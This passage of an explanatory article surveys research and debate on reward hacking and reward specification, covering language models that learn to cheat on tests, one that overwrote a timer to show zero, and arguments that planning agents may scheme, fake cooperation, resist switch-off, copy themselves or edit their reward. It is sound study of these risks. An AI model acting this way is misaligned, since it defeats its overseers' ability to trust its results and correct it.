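Context had much less influence on the cheating itself. Golechha and colleagues trained the small OLMo model with each of six additions to its prompt, including one that told it not to cheat and one that called cheating misaligned. It learned to cheat in all six cases, soonest when the prompt encouraged cheating and latest when the prompt forbade it.

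Yudelson and Ivanov took a model that had already learned to cheat and, partway through training, added a warning that interfering with the tests was "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable". The model obeyed briefly and its reward fell. Soon both the cheating and the reward rose again, and the model's reasoning never mentioned the warning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that condemning cheating made other misconduct worse, presumably because a model that cheats anyway is also disobeying. Yudelson and Ivanov looked for this effect and didn't find it, and Jose couldn't reproduce it in training on fixed examples.

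The same pressure exists in commercial training, where models earn reward by passing imperfect tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were reward hacking. Despite extensive training in how to behave, these models cheated on tasks where they could have recognised that the developers wanted an honest solution.

The KL penalty, which is meant to keep a model close to its earlier behavior, may preserve the style of its written reasoning without preventing it from cheating. In a few of Golechha and colleagues' runs, a model trained with a stronger penalty still cheated about as often, but its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The model had kept its old way of explaining itself and changed only the program that earned the reward. Golechha and colleagues haven't run enough repetitions to be sure of the cause.

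Reward can also promote good conduct when developers score conduct directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios and rewarded beneficial traits (*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, 2026). The models improved on dozens of tests, including in areas the training hadn't covered, and the gains persisted when testers tried to undo them.

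On this evidence, reward largely determines whether a model adopts a rewarded behavior, provided the model sometimes tries it. The model's existing associations have more influence on conduct that isn't rewarded or penalized, such as whether to frame a colleague. How much more is uncertain, because the effect was large at Anthropic, moderate in Llama and nearly absent in Kimi and GPT-OSS. A sentence in the training prompt can change those associations with little effort, and in Llama it worked better than 56,000 documents.

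A model trained with inoculation has still practised cheating. Jose and Stastny also trained Llama on a version of the same problems with the loopholes closed. The model didn't learn to cheat and its other behaviour didn't get worse, so it didn't need an inoculation prompt.

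## What do researchers conclude about the importance of reward specification?

Jose and Stastny corrected the reward when they closed the loopholes in Llama's programming tests. Researchers disagree about how much such corrections matter, partly because they are considering different kinds of agents.

### A few lines of code

Steven Byrnes thinks that the reward function, though a tiny part of an agent's source code, has a massive influence on what the agent ends up doing. For example, AlphaZero would learn to lose if it were rewarded for losing. Yet he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it. He expects a powerful agent with the wrong reward function to be indifferent to whether people live or die, and says that nobody knows what the right one is.

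Reward is hard to specify partly because nearly all reward functions depend only on what can be seen from outside the agent. Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, calls these "behaviorist" and points out that a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.5 for a lie that goes unnoticed and −1 for a lie that is caught. If the probability of being caught is c, the average reward for lying is 0.5(1 − c) − c, which is positive whenever c is below one third. Training therefore discourages lies that are likely to be caught and encourages the others. Byrnes expects this to end in *scheming*, where an agent pretends to cooperate while it looks for a chance to escape control.

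People often behave well even when nobody will find out. Byrnes attributes this to some inborn drives that respond to thoughts as well as to events, so that merely imagining a friend's disapproval is unpleasant. If that is right, a reward function can produce some real concern for others, but nobody knows how to write such a function for a machine. It would have to recognise the relevant thoughts inside a learned network, which is as hard as finding "human welfare" in a world model.

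Byrnes also describes a dilemma about how long to keep adjusting an agent's motives. If the motives fit the reward function too closely, the agent will exploit its mistakes. If the adjustment stops early, the agent keeps whatever it has learned by then, including any misunderstandings.

All of this is a prediction about agents that don't exist yet. Byrnes thinks it would also apply to language models, but only if their competence came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

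### Companies that want agents to learn from experience

Two new companies are trying to build agents closer to the ones Byrnes worries about. David Silver, formerly head of reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, now leads one of them, Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever in Europe according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). Its stated goal is superintelligence, which it is committed to reaching through reinforcement learning. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor, is backing the company.

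*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* (Huang and Lin), an announcement by another investor, describes a "superlearner" that discovers all its knowledge through its own experience, without pretraining or imitation. If Ineffable keeps to that plan, its agents will lack both of these channels, through which much human intent reaches today's language models.

Richard Sutton left the startup Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want to build an agent that never stops learning and uses only about 20 watts, roughly as much as a human brain. In Sequoia's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed says that the people who build simulators and datasets are a bottleneck, and that agents should learn their own simulators from experience. Designers also convey intent by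 controlling training situations, and they would lose much of that control. Sutton doesn't object to prior knowledge, though, and expects people to copy trained robots instead of starting each one from scratch, in which case a copy would begin with whatever values the original had learned.

Oak Lab's agents probably won't be strictly model-free. *The Oak Architecture*, an outline of Sutton's design, describes an agent that learns a world model and plans with it. But if such an agent has to learn from its rewards what to value, as MuZero does, planning gives it no more information about what its designers want.

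### A reward that adapts to its user

Silver and Sutton have proposed a way to steer such agents. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that human ratings put a ceiling on performance, because an agent can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They would rather use measurements of what actually happens, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels. If a user asked for help with getting fitter, a neural network would combine the user's heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward. The user's satisfaction would then be used to adjust that network. One way to write this is

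$$\max_\phi\ U(\pi_\phi), \qquad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_\phi(g_t)\right]$$

Here g_t is the measurements at step t, φ is the weights of the reward network, and U is the user's satisfaction with the resulting policy. The agent learns mostly from plentiful measurements, and a small amount of human feedback determines which measurements count. If the agent started making far too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change the reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton concede that this approach doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

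Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that a powerful agent could game any of these rewards. It could raise the step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. If the reward depended on Spanish exam results, it could bribe the examiner. If the reward included the user's feedback, the agent would have a reason to manipulate the user. Byrnes calls the range of possible rewards a "snake pit". If all of them are dangerous when a powerful agent maximises them, a better way to choose among them doesn't help.

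Silver and Sutton's best answer is that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error, as they do when somebody games a target at work. Byrnes agrees that this works today, when designers can train an agent, see what it does, change the reward and try again. But he argues that an agent that plans well enough will expect correction and plan around it. It might behave well until the designers can no longer switch it off. They disagree largely about how capable an agent can become before correction stops working.

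Researchers also disagree about the value of strategies that people don't understand. Silver and Sutton consider finding such strategies a main benefit of learning from experience. Other DeepMind researchers developed MONA, which gives up these strategies for safety. Byrnes thinks MONA is too limiting and that very capable agents will probably need long-term goals, but he regards this as bad news.

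### Reward as a shaper of behavior

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) bases a safety argument on the fact that the REINFORCE update does not require the trained network to have reward as its goal. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to this, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because training never strengthened any computations about the button. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would gradually turn the robot into one that pursues button presses instead of collecting rubbish.

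Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't imply the agents will want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, for example, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't try to maximise that. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin to the end of the level are another example.

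Turner concludes that designers should stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximise, because they won't get an agent that maximises it, and should instead ask which rewards, in which situations, will build good ways of thinking. A reward chosen for that purpose needn't accurately describe what the designers want. Shang and colleagues' half-right answers are a small example, since a model can learn faster if these answers earn no reward, even though they have some value. On this view, the choice of rewards still matters a great deal, as a way of teaching the agent.

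Byrnes also distinguishes an agent's reward function from its goals, but finds the difference much more worrying. Many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, even though their brains would reward taking them. Some even change what their brains reward, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. Byrnes asks the reader to imagine having programmed that person's reward function. An agent that can overrule or edit its reward function is hard to predict, even if its values happen to be good.

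### Does training favor agents that pursue reward?

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the backflip experiment, disagreed with Turner in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. Christiano argues that if an agent understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to earn reward will tend to work better than trying to complete the task, so training should favor the first approach over time. The two would do equally well only if the reward tracked the task perfectly. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, gives the example of a model trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Suppose a cleaning robot that aims for clean floors earns an average reward of 0.95 per episode, and one that aims for the rater's approval earns 0.97. Over millions of episodes, this small difference consistently favors aiming for approval.

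Turner answers that an agent influences its own training. For example, an agent that has always earned a reward of 1 for reaching raspberries might face a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If it can foresee that getting the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries, it may stay out of the maze, and then training never changes its goal. Jacob Cannell objects that an agent able to predict the update could also predict the larger reward, and that a sensible planner would go for the blueberry.

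Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues that even a model-free algorithm can train a network that itself plans for reward. Suppose there are two levers, and only the left one usually gives a reward. A simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to pull it. If the levers then swap roles, the network keeps pulling the left one until further training slowly changes its weights. Now suppose another network has a memory of its recent rewards and is trained while the levers swap from time to time. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches, although its weights no longer change.

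In effect, this network has learned to estimate whether a swap has happened. Suppose the good lever pays out 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the initial probability of a swap is 1%. Each failure is four times as likely after a swap, so after k failures in a row the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{swap})}{P(\text{no swap})} = \frac{1}{99} \times 4^k$$

After three failures the odds are still below even, but after four they are about 2.6 to 1, so the network should switch after the fourth. The REINFORCE update doesn't include this calculation, but a network that approximates the calculation earns more reward.

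Gwern's example refutes the general claim that model-free training can't produce an agent that pursues reward. But it depends on a network that can observe its past rewards, and on training in which no fixed habit works for long. Training puts much less pressure on a cleaning robot to pursue reward if the robot never observes its reward and always finds crumbs in the study. A language model that works on varied tasks and reads its own test results is closer to the example.

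Many readers took the cheating of recent language models as evidence against Turner. Turner replies in a later essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, that special-casing a test is different from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. When Anthropic researchers tried to lead Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. A commenter mentions a harder case, in which a model that was asked to make a program faster overwrote the timer to show zero.

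Turner has also become less confident in the original argument, which assumed that an agent forms its goals before it knows what reward is. A language model has already read about reward when reward training begins, so the training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. It is hard to tell whether this has happened, because a model that writes about getting a high reward may just mean doing well.

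An agent could also pursue something close to reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes an agent that seeks the return credited to its current action from one that tries to get selected for deployment. The second might give up reward in training if that made developers more likely to select it.

### Intent from pretraining and written principles

Some argue that in language models, pretraining and written principles now carry most of the designers' intent. Byrnes accepts much of this for the models of early 2025. Pretraining turns what a model observes directly into what it does. When the next letter in a text is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a" in that context. People learn differently. Someone who sees a stranger queuing for ice cream learns what the queue leads to, but joins it only if they want ice cream. Byrnes therefore thinks that a language model's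 apparent kindness is some evidence that the kindness isn't faked, because the model inherits most of its habits from human writing.

If a model already has good habits when reward training begins, the reward can leave much of the intended behavior unspecified. For example, one coding model rarely cheated even though its tests allowed it. Written principles can add to those habits, as Anthropic found when it trained Claude on documents about its constitution.

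But reward can override what a model learned in pretraining, as it did in the sign-flip accident. Byrnes adds that as the models have come to get more of their abilities from reinforcement learning, sociopathic behavior has become somewhat more common.

Written principles don't always replace the reward. If a second model uses them to grade answers, the people who write the principles still face the usual problems of incomplete criteria and a judge that makes mistakes, although they can at least state the criteria in English.

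### The written reward as evidence

In the lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025), Van Roy explains misspecified rewards with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food, water and daughter. His wish misstated what he wanted, and it came true exactly as stated. Stuart Russell, who uses the same story in *Human Compatible* (2019), blames the standard practice of giving a machine a fixed objective. He would have machines remain uncertain about what people want, like the assistant in an assistance game.

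Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues applied this idea to reward functions in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Their agent assumes that the designers chose the written reward because it led to good behavior in the environment they had in mind. If w is what they really want, w̃ the reward they wrote, and M the environment they wrote it for, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\text{true return under } w \mid \text{agent trained on } \tilde w \text{ in } M\right]\right)$$

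The agent uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to what the designers probably want.

Suppose the cleaning robot's written reward doesn't mention vases, and the robot initially gives a 50% chance that its designers don't mind a broken vase and a 50% chance that they would count it as −1. If their simulator had no vase, a penalty would have made no difference there, so its absence is not evidence either way, and the probability that they mind stays at 50%. In the real flat, going through the vase then has an expected value of 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 and the detour 0.66, so the robot takes the detour.

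Suppose the simulator did have a vase on the short route. Designers who minded the vase breaking would probably have noticed it and added a penalty. With β at 5, and a choice between adding that penalty and leaving it out, the missing penalty lowers the probability that they mind to about 2%, and the robot drives through the vase. The same written reward leads to different behavior depending on what the designers had a chance to notice.

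Silver and Sutton's proposal also lets the reward change, but their agent maximises whatever the reward currently is. An agent that is unsure what its designers want has a reason of its own to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues showed this in another paper, *The Off-Switch Game*. Let u be the unknown value to a person of something the robot is about to do. If the person knows u and will switch the robot off whenever u is negative, then

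$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)] \ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[u],\,0)$$

The left side is the value of letting the person decide, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. If u is equally likely to be 3 or −2, acting without permission is worth 0.5 on average and letting the person decide is worth 1.5.

If the robot is sure of u, the two sides are equal and it gains nothing by deferring. Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Once the agent has learned all it can about people's wishes, it no longer has a reason to let them correct it, even if its way of learning was faulty and its conclusions are wrong. Byrnes raises this objection and also suspects that algorithms compatible with this approach would be much less powerful than those companies are trying to build. Inverse reward design has a practical limit too, because the agent needs to know which environment its designers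 had in mind and to have considered that vases might matter.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on where an agent starts and how much reward training follows. An idealised method called the natural policy gradient makes this easy to calculate. If cheating earns Δr more than honesty, the odds of an honest answer after n updates with step size η are

$$\frac{\pi_n(\text{honest})}{\pi_n(\text{cheat})} = \frac{\rho(\text{honest})}{\rho(\text{cheat})}\; e^{-\eta n \Delta r}$$

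Suppose ρ, the model before reward training, favors honesty over cheating by 60 to 1, and the learning rate η is 0.01. Cheating becomes as likely as honesty after about 820 updates if it earns 0.5 more reward, and after about 4,100 if it earns 0.1 more. If it earns no more than honesty, it never catches up. An agent that starts with no preference between the two favors cheating from the first update if cheating earns even slightly more.

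People who trust pretraining implicitly assume large starting odds and either few updates or a small Δr. Byrnes considers agents that start without such odds and learn almost everything from reward, so both views can be right about their own cases. The formula leaves out exploration and Turner's point that an agent may influence which experiences it learns from.

The importance of reward specification also depends on whether the agent plans. Turner added a note in 2023 that his original essay was about model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. Byrnes writes about agents that plan with a world model. Gwern's lever example shows that model-free training can produce such agents.

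Turner and Gwern disagree even about AlphaZero. Gwern argues that its search, given enough time, would find the true result of every line of play, so its learned estimates are only a shortcut to the reward. When ahead, programs of this type will give up pieces or territory to make a win safer, because the reward depends only on winning, not on the margin. Turner replies that in practice the learned estimates mostly determine how AlphaZero plays, and they may favor something that was only correlated with winning in training.

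Byrnes argues that planning makes any mistake in an agent's estimates of how good a plan is more serious. If the estimates wrongly favor a plan in which the agent copies itself onto other computers or edits its reward function, the reward can correct them only after the agent has carried out the plan.

Hadfield-Menell and Russell's proposal also depends on planning. To treat a reward as evidence of what the people who wrote it want, an agent needs some model of those people and has to choose its actions based on what they probably meant. A Q-learner that gets a reward of 0 for breaking a vase uses the 0 to update its value estimates, without inferring whether they meant to allow it.
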